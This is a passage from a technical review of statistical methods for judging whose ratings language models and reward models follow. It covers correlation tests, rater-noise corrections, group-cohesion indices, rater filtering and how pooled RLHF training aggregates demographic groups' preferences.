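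The choice between correlation and exact matching can by itself reverse a result. In an additional test on two of the datasets, Llama 3.1 8B's labels correlated significantly better with white raters' averages than with Black raters', but exactly matched Black raters' labels more often. Mistral 7B showed the same reversal on POPQUORN, although its matches were analysed for both datasets together. A likely reason is that correlation ignores how high a group's ratings are overall, while exact matching does not. Black raters in POPQUORN gave higher offensiveness ratings than white raters, 2.10 against 1.87 on average, and both models matched high ratings more often than low ones. A model that gives high ratings can often match the labels of a group that also rates high, even if it ranks the comments more like a group that gives lower ratings.

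### Steiger's test for two correlations

Alipour and colleagues used Steiger's (1980) test to check whether a model's ratings correlate better with one group's ratings than with another's. Both correlations involve the same model ratings of the same items, so their sampling errors are related. An unusual set of items that raises the model's correlation with one group will probably also raise its correlation with the other. A test that treats the two correlations as independent therefore overstates the uncertainty in their difference.

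The test first transforms each correlation r to z(r) = ½ log[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], whose sampling error hardly depends on r. Write r_A and r_B for the model's correlations with the two groups, r̄ for their average, ρ for the correlation between the groups and n for the number of items. Then

Z = [z(r_A) − z(r_B)] · √(n − 3) / √(2 − 2c),

c = [ρ(1 − 2r̄²) − ½r̄²(1 − 2r̄² − ρ²)] / (1 − r̄²)²,

where c estimates the correlation between the two sampling errors. A Z beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

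In the previous section's example, the model correlated at 0.60 with one group and 0.55 with another, and the groups correlated at 0.80 with each other. With 350 items, c is 0.72 and Z is 1.85 (p = 0.06). Setting c to zero, as if the correlations came from separate samples, would give Z = 0.98 (p = 0.32). If the groups correlated at 0.95, Z would be 3.6. When groups nearly agree, conditional weights are unstable, but a given difference between the two correlations is easier to detect.

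Of the 15 comparisons between Black and white raters, one for each combination of model and dataset, 14 were significant at the 5% level after a correction for multiple testing. Only six remained significant when the researchers used each group's majority label instead of its average. On POPQUORN, this change lowered GPT-4o mini's correlation with white raters from 0.67 to 0.56, while its correlation with Black raters went from 0.42 to 0.43. The average and the majority label are nearly the same with one or two raters, but with six or seven the average contains more information, so part of the white raters' higher correlation came from there being more of them. Steiger's test can't detect this because it only tests whether two correlations differ, not why they do.

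### Results from newer models

The models in these four studies date from 2024 or earlier. The nearest replication on newer models is *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026), which tested 23 open-weight models, including versions of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and OLMo 3, on POPQUORN's two tasks and on tweets rated for intimacy. It compared each model's distribution of ratings with each group's, using the Wasserstein-based alignment measure of Santurkar and colleagues, and did not fit a regression.

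Models without instruction tuning were closer to white raters than to Black raters by 0.089 on average, and instruction-tuned models by 0.047. On a five-point scale, these gaps are about 0.36 and 0.19 points, and the second is close to what Schäfer and colleagues found. Gender gaps were below 0.01. The larger gap before tuning suggests that much of the difference does not come from raters' preference labels. But the untuned models' ratings were spread almost evenly over the scale, which resembles the combined ratings of six people more than the rating of one. When Occhipinti and colleagues compared groups with equal numbers of raters, the gaps shrank, but the order of the groups stayed the same for the tuned models and most of the untuned ones.

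Two other studies give mixed results. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models with people on 25 questions about what is reasonable, and found the models closer to older, white, male and more educated respondents. Schäfer and colleagues found the opposite age pattern for offensiveness, with models further from older raters. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) ran 21 tests for differences in error rates between groups on three datasets, and none was significant after correction. But on one dataset the model disagreed with 38% of Black raters' labels and 23–30% of other ethnic groups' labels, so the tests may have had too little data to detect a difference.

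### What a low R² can establish

Several of these papers infer from the regressions' poor fit that demographics matter little. In Schäfer and colleagues' study, all the demographic attributes together explained 1.2–1.6% of the variation in distance. Alipour and colleagues report a pseudo-R², which measures how much better a logistic regression predicts the outcomes than a constant would. It was 0.015 with gender, ethnicity and dataset as predictors, and rose to 0.213 when they added what they call confounders.

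A minority can differ a great deal from the majority without accounting for much variation, because most labels come from other people. If a share p of the labels comes from the group, the gap is δ and the outcome's standard deviation is s, group membership alone explains

R² = p(1 − p)(δ/s)².

With p = 0.12, s = 0.8 and a gap of 0.22 points, R² is 0.8%. Even a gap of a full standard deviation would give an R² of only 11%. The gap is a better guide than R² to how much a group's members are affected.

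The rise to 0.213 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Alipour and colleagues calculated their added predictors from the same labels that the regression is meant to explain:

- *Difficulty* is higher the more evenly an item's labels are spread over the possible answers.
- *Sensitivity* is the rater's rank among the people who labelled the item, with the person who found it most offensive at the top.
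- *Agreement within the group* is higher the closer the rater's label is to the average label of their own gender or ethnic group.
- The offensiveness label itself is a further control, to allow for models that label too much or too little as offensive.

Difficulty had one of the two largest coefficients, but some of its effect is arithmetic. The two biggest datasets supply 91% of the labels and have fewer than three labels per post. When two raters label a post differently, the model can match at most one of them. Difficulty is also the same for everyone who labelled a post, so it can't explain why a model matches one of them and not another. It can account for a gap between groups only if the groups labelled different posts. The same applies to Brown and colleagues' strongest predictor, a similar measure of disagreement. They reran their regressions without it and found much the same demographic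 gaps.

Adding the confounders to Alipour and colleagues' regressions did not eliminate the demographic gaps. The table shows the coefficients relative to white raters, without and with the confounders.

| Model | Black raters | Asian raters | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −0.071 → −0.118 | −0.175 → −0.127 | 0.015 → 0.213 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −0.035 → −0.025 | −0.183 → −0.103 | 0.010 → 0.166 |
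| Solar 10.7B | −0.073 → −0.177 | −0.215 → −0.149 | 0.016 → 0.288 |

The gap for Black raters grew after adjustment for GPT-4o mini and Solar. If the match rate for white raters is 60%, GPT-4o mini's coefficients correspond to a gap of about 1.7 points before adjustment and 2.9 after. Some of that growth may be the scale effect in logistic coefficients described in the previous section.

The measure of agreement within the group may have contributed too. Each post has only two or three labels, so a Black rater is often the only Black rater on a post. If the group average includes the rater's own label, that rater agrees with it perfectly. The regression then predicts that the model will match that rater more often than it does, and the coefficient for Black raters becomes more negative to offset the error. The gap grew most for Solar, where agreement within ethnic groups had the largest coefficient,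 and did not grow for Gemini, where that coefficient was smallest.

### Adjusting away the difference

Adjusting for raters' sensitivity raises a more basic problem, because it can remove the kind of difference the researcher set out to find. Suppose 20% of group A's raters and 60% of group B's are strict about insults. A lenient model matches 40% of strict raters' labels and 70% of other raters' labels, whichever group they belong to. Its match rate is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 70 = 64% for A and 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 70 = 52% for B. A regression that adjusts for strictness gives a gap of zero, because the two groups have the same match rate among strict raters and among the others. But the model's labels still match B's 12 percentage points less often than A's, because more of B's raters are strict.

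Statisticians call adjusting for strictness in this example over-adjustment. Strictness is how group membership affects the match rate, so removing it removes the effect. A confounder, by contrast, distorts a comparison from outside, as when one group happened to label the harder posts. An adjusted gap of zero shows that the model treats equally strict members of both groups alike, but not that it serves the groups equally well.

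Controlling for the rater's own label is stricter still. If two people give the same post the same label, the model matches both or neither, so there can be no group gap within a post and label. Any gap that survives this control must come from differences between posts. For example, the model may label posts harmless more often when Black raters call them offensive than when white raters do. That difference is useful to know, but it no longer measures how often the model contradicts each group.

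The reason to adjust is that one strict rater can otherwise shift a whole group's result. The Social Bias Inference Corpus has over 109,000 labels from only 280 people, of whom about 4% (11 or 12 people) are Black. Suppose a group has ten raters, and the model matches nine of them 60% of the time. It matches the tenth, who is unusually strict and supplied 40% of the group's labels, 35% of the time. The group's match rate is then 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 35 = 50%, ten points below that of the other nine. A few raters may also explain Schäfer and colleagues' largest coefficients. On politeness, their models were 0.34 to 0.57 points further from people who had not finished high school than from other educational groups, but that group supplied only 76 of the 11,151 labels, probably from three or four people.

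A random intercept for each rater deals with this problem without removing the group's difference. It stops a prolific rater from dominating, so the estimate for the group of ten moves from 50% towards 57.5%, the simple average over people. It also widens the standard error to reflect how few people there are. Schäfer and colleagues included such an intercept, and the gap for Black raters remained significant for both models on both tasks. The standard deviation of the intercepts, 0.23 to 0.32 points, was larger than that gap, so individuals differ by more than the groups do on average.

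A researcher who also wants to know why a gap exists can measure each rater's strictness on a separate set of items, so that no label appears on both sides of the equation, and report the gap with and without adjusting for strictness. In the example of groups A and B, the gap would be zero with the adjustment and 12 points without it. The researcher can test whether the strictness is typical of the group or only of the people who happened to sign up by drawing a fresh sample of raters from the same group, but not by adding control variables.

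## How well a few raters stand for a group, and a group for its members

A new sample of raters from the same group would give somewhat different averages, and the difference tends to be larger when the sample is small. This affects every measure described so far, because datasets seldom contain equal numbers of raters from each group. In DICES-350, the groups that *AltRA-Test* compares range from 75 people with a college degree to 7 people in a residual education category. A model can appear to follow the graduates only because 75 people give a more accurate average than 7.

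### How reliability grows with the number of raters

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measured group mean that is not due to which few raters were asked. To calculate it, treat each rating as the sum of the group's view of the item (the average over all its members) and the rater's own deviation from that view. On a scale where single ratings have a variance of 1, let r be the variance of the group's view across items. It is also the correlation between the ratings of two randomly chosen members. The deviations have a variance of 1 − r, and averaging over n raters reduces this to (1 − r)/n. The reliability of the average is therefore

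R = r / [r + (1 − r)/n] = nr / [1 + (n − 1)r].

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. Noise in a group's mean multiplies the mean's correlation with the model's scores by √R. The table shows the effect when r is 0.2 and those scores correlate at 0.60 with the group's true view.

| Raters | Reliability | Measured correlation with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 7 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
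| 22 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| 75 | 0.95 | 0.58 |

A model equally close to both groups thus shows a gap of 0.10 in correlation when one group's panel has 7 raters and the other's has 75. The gap may well be statistically significant, because the two measured correlations really do differ.

An r of 0.2 is realistic for safety ratings. *AltRA-Test* puts agreement among all DICES-350 raters at 0.20, and Prabhakaran and colleagues found values from 0.07 to 0.24 within demographic groups. Movva and colleagues report that the median rater's verdicts correlated at 0.51 with the average verdict, which implies an r of 0.26, because one person's correlation with a precise average is about √r. The lower figures come from Krippendorff's alpha, which counts a difference in overall strictness as disagreement. When the same people judge every item, as in DICES-350, strictness shifts all of a rater's verdicts together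 and doesn't lower the correlation, so 0.26 is the more suitable figure. Strictness does add noise to the group means if different people judge different items, as in POPQUORN, and r should then reflect that noise.

The formula also helps to check an inference by Pei and Jurgens. They found that an older set of offensiveness scores had a correlation of 0.66 with white raters and about 0.4 with Black raters, and inferred that white annotators had probably produced the older scores. A typical comment had six or seven white raters and about one Black rater. With r between 0.2 and 0.3, that difference in numbers alone would reduce a correlation of 0.66 to between 0.37 and 0.42, so the gap between the correlations is almost no evidence that the original annotators were white.

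Movva and colleagues found that GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the average rating, compared with 0.51 for the median rater. But one person's ratings include that person's own deviations, and averaging two people's ratings would raise the human correlation to about 0.64.

### Noisy predictors in a joint regression

In a regression on two groups' means, noise in one mean also distorts the other group's weight. Suppose group A has 75 raters and group B has 7, r is 0.2 in both, and their true views correlate at ρ = 0.8. Measure each true view on a scale where its standard deviation is 1. The noise in a group's mean then has variance v = (1 − R)/R, which is 0.053 for A and 0.571 for B. If the true weights are β_A and β_B, least squares on the measured means gives, on average,

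b_A = [(1 + v_B)(β_A + ρβ_B) − ρ(β_B + ρβ_A)] / [(1 + v_A)(1 + v_B) − ρ²],

and the same expression with A and B exchanged for b_B.

| True weights on A and B | Estimates with 75 and 7 raters | Estimates with 7 raters from each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.37 and 0.45 | 0.76 and 0.76 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.92 and 0.04 | 0.51 and 0.25 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.45 and 0.41 | 0.25 and 0.51 |

In the first row, the model follows both groups equally, but the large panel appears to have three times the weight of the small one. In the last row, the model follows only the group with the small panel, yet the regression gives the other group slightly more weight. Because the groups mostly agree, the large panel's accurate average of 75 people also predicts the other group's judgements well, and the regression uses it to compensate for noise in the small panel's average. Collecting more items would make these estimates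 more precise but would not correct the error.

### Equal panels and corrections for noise

The simplest remedy is to draw 7 of A's 75 raters at random, run the analysis, and average the results over several hundred such draws. The measured correlations are then about 0.48 for both groups, and the last column of the table no longer favours A. But the difference between the weights is much too small. In the last row it is 0.26 when it should be 1. With equal panels and equal r, the difference shrinks by the factor

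(1 − ρ) / [(1 − ρ) + v], where v = (1 − r)/(nr).

The factor is 0.50 with 20 raters per group and 0.80 with 80. A panel that measures a group's overall view fairly well may still measure the small difference between two groups' views badly.

Panels of the same size also differ in reliability if members of one group agree with each other more than members of another do. Prabhakaran and colleagues report agreement of 0.238 among Latina women and 0.073 among Asian women. Nine raters from each group would give reliabilities of 0.74 and 0.41, so a model with a true correlation of 0.60 with both groups would show correlations of 0.52 and 0.39 with the two panels. A panel of Asian women would need about 36 members to match the reliability of nine Latina women.

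A correction for attenuation adjusts for such differences by dividing each measured correlation by √R. In the example of 7 and 75 raters, 0.48/√0.64 and 0.58/√0.95 both come to 0.60. The division enlarges the standard error by the same factor, and the correction is only as good as the estimate of r. With an r of 0.073 for the nine Asian women, a measured correlation of 0.39 becomes 0.60, but if their true r were 0.12, it should become 0.53. A researcher should therefore estimate r again in each resampling of the raters, so that the final result reflects the uncertainty in r.

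For a joint regression, the equivalent is an errors-in-variables model. The researcher estimates how much of each group mean's variance is noise and subtracts it before solving for the weights. In the example, the measured variances are 1.053 and 1.571. Subtracting the noise, 0.053 and 0.571, leaves 1 for each group, and solving then gives the true weights in every row of the table.

A regression corrected for rater noise cannot separate groups whose true views are nearly identical. The correlation between two groups' true views is approximately their agreement with each other divided by the square root of the product of their internal agreements. For men and women in DICES-350, using Prabhakaran and colleagues' figures, it is 0.175/√(0.187 × 0.160) = 1.01. A true correlation cannot exceed 1, so the excess is sampling error, but the figures give no evidence that men and women rank the conversations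 differently. Here the corrected regression would have no unique solution, and a tiny change in the estimated noise could reverse the weights.

### How many raters, and how many items

Movva and colleagues found DICES-350 too small to compare GPT-4's agreement with different groups. Their shuffling test can be used to estimate roughly how much more data would be needed. If the range of 0.44 to 0.64 for Latina women, a group of about a dozen, covers 95% of shuffles, the standard deviation is about 0.05, and the test would detect a real difference of about 0.14 four times in five. Detecting a difference of 0.05 equally often would take about eight times as many people, or roughly a hundred Latina women.

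*AltRA-Test* avoids unequal panels by drawing three raters at a time from every group, whatever its size. Of the four models that passed with pooled raters, only Gemma 3 12B also passed in all 13 groups. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only with Latinx raters, while GPT-5.6 Luna failed in three groups. Latinx raters agreed closely with one another (0.25), which makes the test stricter, but this explains at most part of Gemini's and Terra's failures, because Black raters agreed almost as closely (0.24) and both models passed with them.

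Chance is another possible explanation. A model with a 95% chance of passing each of 13 independent tests would pass all of them only 51% of the time. The true figure would be higher because these tests overlap, with the same people appearing in an age group, a gender group and so on. The procedure also resamples items but not people, so its result for Latinx raters applies only to the 22 people recruited. With a different 22, the narrowly failing models might have passed.

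The pooled test has a different weakness, which *AltRA-Test* shows in simulations with two groups of raters who hold different views. When one group greatly outnumbered the other, a model that ignored the smaller group passed easily, while a model that followed the smaller group rarely passed, even if its labels were less noisy than people's.

Researchers disagree about whether to spend a fixed budget on more items or on more raters per item. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied this choice with a simulator in *Forest vs Tree*. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, they fitted the simulator to five real datasets and compared a model with a deliberately worsened version. The usual three to five raters per item were often too few, and reliable comparisons generally took more than ten. About 1,000 ratings in total could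 be enough if they were divided well between items and raters. The best division was many items with few raters each for checking a model against the majority vote, but fewer items with many more raters each for comparing it with the full spread of responses.

Other studies disagree on whether to collect more ratings per item or to rate more items. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that as many as 100 ratings per item can make better use of a fixed budget than fewer. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rankings of systems were more stable when each of n documents had one rating than when half as many had two. That comparison covered only one and two ratings per item, and a ranking of systems depends on averages over all documents, so it provides little evidence about measuring disagreement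 on each document.

The best split between items and raters per item depends on whether the researcher wants to detect a difference between groups or measure its size. Suppose a researcher can collect 7,000 ratings from each of two groups whose views correlate at 0.8, with r = 0.2. If new raters judge each item, 1,000 items with 7 raters each give an estimated difference in weights that is almost twice as precise, relative to its size, as 93 items with 75 raters each. But the first design shrinks the estimated difference to about a quarter of its true value, while the second shrinks it only to about four fifths. If the researcher corrects for the noise, the design with more items is better. The correction requires an estimate of r, so at least some items need two or more raters per group.

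That calculation does not hold when the same few people judge every item, because adding items then improves the estimate of those people's judgements but not of their group's. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounts for the way each rater's habits persist from item to item. For one error measure on DICES, this raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100, and on a toxicity dataset it raised the number from 9 to 20.

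### Removing inconsistent raters

A developer may discard unreliable raters instead of recruiting more. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings don't express a preference. One PRISM participant scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, as 10, 50 and 100. They also examined PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated prompts for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100. When two prompts made the same request in different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

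Spearman–Brown treats both such wavering and lasting differences between members of a group as noise that shrinks as more people's ratings are averaged. Suppose the group's view accounts for 20% of the variance in single ratings, lasting personal differences for 40% and wavering for 40%. The average of seven people's ratings then has a reliability of 0.64. Asking each of them twice raises it to 0.70, while asking 14 people once raises it to 0.78 with the same number of ratings. Repeated questions are mainly useful for finding out how much of the noise is wavering and how much is lasting differences.

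When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm reversed for 18.6% of prompts. They measured consistency without repeated questions, by dividing the variance of a person's ratings within a harm theme, such as violence, by the variance expected if the prompts were grouped at random. They treat a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones.

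A careful rater can also have a ratio near 1. If one person gives every violence prompt 90 and every misinformation prompt 30, the ratio is zero, because the ratings never vary within a theme. If another person gives the severe prompts in each theme 90 and the mild ones 30, the ratings vary as much within themes as across them, so the ratio is about 1. This is true even if that person would give exactly the same ratings next week. Filtering on this measure may therefore remove people who rate by severity and keep people who rate by topic.

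The size of the effect is also uncertain. In simulations with five raters per prompt, the majority verdict changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half of the raters voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. The total of 28 is 18.7% of the dataset's 150 prompts, so the headline figure probably adds the two. If so, removing the less consistent half changed only about 11% of verdicts.

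The more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, so filtering out the others makes the panel stricter. Demographic traits hardly predicted the ratio, which suggests that the filter would not remove an entire group, but it could still shift each group's average. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether filtering improves a reward model. A safer filter would use true repeats, and they suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. Reporting a model's agreement with each group before and after filtering would show how much the result depends on the filter.

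Removing low-quality raters can also affect some groups more than others. Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 such raters from DICES-350. *AltRA-Test* kept all 123 raters, while Prabhakaran and colleagues kept 104. Comparing the group sizes in the two papers suggests that six of the 19 were Black, five Asian, five white and three multiracial, and that none was Latinx. Results for the same group from the two versions of the dataset are therefore not strictly comparable.

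### Whether a demographic group has a common view

Even a perfectly measured group mean may represent nobody in particular. If half the women in a panel rate a reply 1 and half rate it 5, their average of 3 is accurate but describes none of them. Prabhakaran and colleagues designed the Group Association Index (GAI), part of their GRASP framework, to test whether raters who share an attribute also share judgements. It compares two kinds of agreement:

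GAI = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else.

A GAI of 1 means that members agree with outsiders as much as with each other, so knowing that a rater belongs to the group doesn't help predict their judgements. A higher value suggests that members share a view that is less common among outsiders. A value below 1 means that members agree with outsiders more than with each other, which may indicate that the group combines people with opposed views. Prabhakaran and colleagues use their shuffling test to check whether a GAI is statistically significant.

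The index mixes two properties, however. Write R_in for agreement within the group, R_out for agreement among the outsiders and ρ for the correlation between the two sides' true views. Agreement between the sides is then approximately ρ√(R_in·R_out), and

GAI = (1/ρ) · √(R_in/R_out).

A group can therefore have a high GAI because its view differs from outsiders' or because its members share outsiders' view but express it with less noise. The table separates these possibilities for DICES-350. The last column is a rough calculation from the published agreement figures.

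| Group | Agreement within group | Agreement with outsiders | GAI | Implied correlation with outsiders' view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| Latinx raters | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 | 0.89 |
| White women | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 | 1.05 |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 | 1.17 |

Latinx raters were the only group defined by a single attribute to have a GAI significantly above 1. But they also agreed unusually well with outsiders, and the implied correlation is about 1, so they seem to have judged much as everyone else did, only more consistently. White men are a better candidate for a distinct view, though there were only nine of them. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute their cohesion to a strong tendency to choose "safe" over "unsafe", by nearly three to one, compared with two to one overall. Such shared leniency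 can raise the GAI even if white men rank the conversations much as others do. The implied correlations for white and Asian women are above 1, which is impossible for a true correlation, and reflect small samples and the way Krippendorff's alpha treats differences in strictness.

### Group cohesion in the DIVE image ratings

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, applied the same index to a larger and better-balanced dataset, DIVE. It contains 1,000 prompts with the images models generated from them. 637 people rated how harmful the images were to themselves and to others. The researchers recruited roughly equal numbers from each of 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity, so the effects of ethnicity and age are easier to separate than in DICES-350, where most of the white raters were older.

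| Group in DIVE | GAI |
|---|---|
| Men / women | 0.98 / 1.04 |
| Generation X or older / Millennials / Generation Z | 0.97 / 1.05 / 1.04 |
| Black / white / South Asian raters | 1.12 / 1.06 / 1.04 |
| Latinx / East Asian raters | 0.99 / 0.98 |
| Black Millennials / Black Generation Z | 1.30 / 1.39 |
| Latinx and East Asian raters of Generation X or older | 0.83 / 0.83 |

Of the 41 values that Rastogi and colleagues report, only three remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and all three concern Black raters. The index for Black raters was 1.12 overall but only 1.06 among the oldest of them, so "Black raters" is too broad a label for the group that shares a view. Men's and women's views again differ little, since the formula above implies a correlation of about 0.99 between them.

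The high GAI of 1.39 for young Black raters could arise in more than one way. They could be as consistent as outsiders but hold a view that correlates with outsiders' at 0.72. They could also hold exactly the same view as outsiders but agree with one another 1.9 times as closely as outsiders agree with one another. The underlying agreement figures can distinguish these cases, so a study that reports the index should report them too.

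Cohesion also depends on the task, so a grouping that matters for insults may not matter for unsafe images. Latinx raters had the highest GAI of any ethnic group in DICES-350 but were at the baseline in DIVE, while white raters went from 0.91 to 1.06. Regional cohesion was stronger in Prabhakaran and colleagues' other dataset, of online comments rated for offensiveness in 21 countries, with values of 1.31 for North America and 1.36 for Sub-Saharan Africa.

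Rastogi and colleagues also estimated how often a group's verdict would differ from everyone else's. For each image, they drew five ratings from the group and five from other raters, and repeated this 100 times. They then kept the images that were unsafe by the group's average rating but safe by the others' average in at least half the draws. They found 24 to 28 such images for each of the Black, Latinx and South Asian groups, or about 6% of the 450 images chosen for possible bias. Repeating the draws gives only limited protection against chance, because each ethnic group supplied only about six ratings per image, so the five ratings drawn barely change from one draw to the next. A new panel of raters might flag a partly different set of images.

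### Individuals, attitudes and clusters

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested how much demographic attributes reveal about individual judgements. The researchers combined five datasets, including DICES-350 and both POPQUORN tasks, for a total of 147,648 labels from 2,614 people. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict the label a particular person gave a particular text. One version received only the text. Others also received the person's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary ID number, or both.

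For raters who appeared in the training data, adding their demographic attributes improved predictions on new texts. Adding their identification numbers improved predictions much more, and including the attributes as well brought no substantial further gain. For raters absent from the training data, neither helped. The attributes had helped mainly with raters whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the data, which let the model use the combination to identify them. Orlikowski and colleagues conclude that the model had learned the habits of individuals rather than those of demographic groups.

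This is good evidence against using demographic profiles to simulate particular people, but weaker evidence that groups have the same average view. Suppose 40% of one group and 30% of another call a comment offensive. The best guess for any member of either group is "not offensive", so knowing the group does not make the guess more accurate, even though the groups differ by ten percentage points. Orlikowski and colleagues scored predictions of individual labels, and a modest shift in a group's average may change few of those predictions.

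People grouped by attitude may judge more alike than people grouped by demographics. Sap and colleagues, for instance, divided raters by their scores on a scale of racist beliefs. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jiang and colleagues in which attitudes directly related to the task influenced labels more than demographics did. But the attitude and the rating can be almost the same thing. If a researcher selects people who say insults are harmless and then finds that they rate insults as harmless, the group is cohesive by definition. Comparing a model with such groups can still show whose opinions it matches, but not whether it serves women or older people worse.

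Clustering goes further and forms groups from the ratings alone, which makes the circularity harder to avoid. If 20 people toss coins to judge ten replies, the ones who called the first reply unsafe form a group that agrees perfectly about that reply. To test whether a cluster has a common view, the researcher has to form it on one set of items and measure its agreement on another. *AltRA-Test* makes the related point that choosing panels for the diversity of their labels cannot distinguish a minority's perspective from noise.

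If people in a cluster also judge new items alike, comparing clusters can reveal a difference that demographic comparisons dilute. Suppose a model matches 80% of the judgements of people in one cluster and 60% of everyone else's. If the cluster includes 60% of younger raters and 40% of older ones, the model matches 72% of younger raters' judgements and 68% of older raters'. The age gap is 4 points, although within each age group the match rate is 20 points lower for people outside the cluster. But a developer can recruit raters by age before collecting any ratings, and can assign new people to a cluster only after they have rated some items.

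## The influence pooled training gives each group

Suppose a regression, corrected for rater noise, gives one group a weight of 0.7 and another a weight of 0.3. To judge whether 0.3 is too little, a researcher needs to know how much influence ordinary training would give that group and how much it ought to have. The researcher can largely calculate the first, but the second depends on why the developer consulted raters.

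### One pair of answers

For example, group A might supply 70% of the labels for a pair of answers and group B 30%. If 90% of raters in A prefer the first answer but only 20% in B do, it gets 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69% of the pooled votes. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores then put it ahead by log(0.69/0.31) = 0.80. With labels from A alone, it would be ahead by 2.20, and with labels from B alone, it would be behind by 1.39.

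*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu et al., 2024) shows that, in general, pooled training learns the average of the groups' votes, weighted by each group's share of the labels. With two groups, the pooled vote differs from one group's vote by the other group's label share times the difference between the two groups' votes. In the example, the pooled vote is 0.3 × 70 = 21 points from A's vote and 0.7 × 70 = 49 points from B's.

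The first answer stays ahead until A's share of the labels falls to

(0.5 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 43%.

If A supplies only 45% of the labels, its preferred answer still wins, because A's raters are closer to unanimous than B's. If 40% of B preferred the first answer instead of 20%, A would need only a little over 20% of the labels. A small group can therefore outvote a larger, more divided one, so a model that matches the small group's preference on some pairs may still be following the pooled vote.

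This gives a benchmark for the regression on several groups' ratings. The researcher uses σ to convert each difference between reward scores back into a probability, then regresses that probability on the groups' unstandardised vote shares. If the reward model has learned the pooled votes and nothing else, the weights equal the label shares, here 0.7 and 0.3. A weight of 0.1 for B would mean something other than its number of labels, such as tendencies from pretraining, had reduced its influence. The label shares should be calculated from the same kind of prompt as the test items, since a group with 30% of all labels may have supplied 60% of those on medical advice.

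The benchmark changes if the developer takes a majority vote before training. With three raters drawn at random from the pool, the first answer wins the vote 77% of the time, and its lead grows from 0.80 to 1.22. With a very large panel, it wins almost every time, so B's dissent disappears from the data. The 43% threshold stays the same, but the losing side has less effect on the size of the lead.

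### More than two answers

When a prompt has three or more answers, the group that supplies most of the labels may not have its favourite answer ranked first, even if every rater is equally decisive. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that pooled Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that a rater prefers the answer to each of the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a model that can give each answer any score.

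Suppose group A supplies 60% of the labels and always ranks three answers X, Y, Z. Group B supplies 40% and always ranks them Y, Z, X. X beats both Y and Z by 60 to 40, so its Borda count is 0.60. Y loses to X by 60 to 40 but beats Z every time, so its count is (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.70. The reward model therefore scores Y highest, although 60% of raters prefer X to Y. Every label counts equally, and Y comes first because all raters prefer it to Z, while B's raters prefer Z to X. A researcher who tested only X against Y might wrongly conclude that B's labels count for more than A's.

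A's raters could make their favourite, X, win by falsely claiming to prefer Z to Y, which would lower Y's count to 0.40 and leave X ahead with 0.60. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters may have an incentive to lie like this whenever a developer pools their choices, because the Borda count can be manipulated this way. Raters would need to know roughly how others vote, which paid contractors seldom do, but an organised group might.

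Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, would select X from the same honest labels. It searches for an answer, or a random mixture of answers, that no other mixture beats in a head-to-head vote. The group that prevails therefore depends on the training method as well as the labels.

### Strong preferences and weak ones

A vote records which answer a rater prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant reduces the benefit to each of the 80% who are well off by one unit and increases it for each of the other 20% by twenty units. The average benefit per user then rises by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units, but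 the vote is still 80 to 20 against mentioning it. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving more weight to extreme preferences would have its own dangers.

If raters choose probabilistically, their votes carry some information about how strongly they prefer an answer, because people are more consistent when they care more, but not enough to recover the average preference. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, construct pairs of populations with the same vote shares but different preferences. In one, everybody values the second answer 0.69 points above the first on the Bradley–Terry scale, so it gets two thirds of the votes. In the other, half the people prefer the second answer by 6.91 points and half prefer the first by 0.69. The second answer again gets two thirds of the votes, although its average lead is now 3.11 points.

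Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average benefit this can cost. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit the method delivers, in the worst case. Each rater's benefit from an answer lies between 0 and 1, and the rater prefers x to y with probability σ(k(u(x) − u(y))), where k measures how consistently choices follow benefits. If each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

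(k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)),

which is 1.08 for k = 1 and 2.53 for k = 5.

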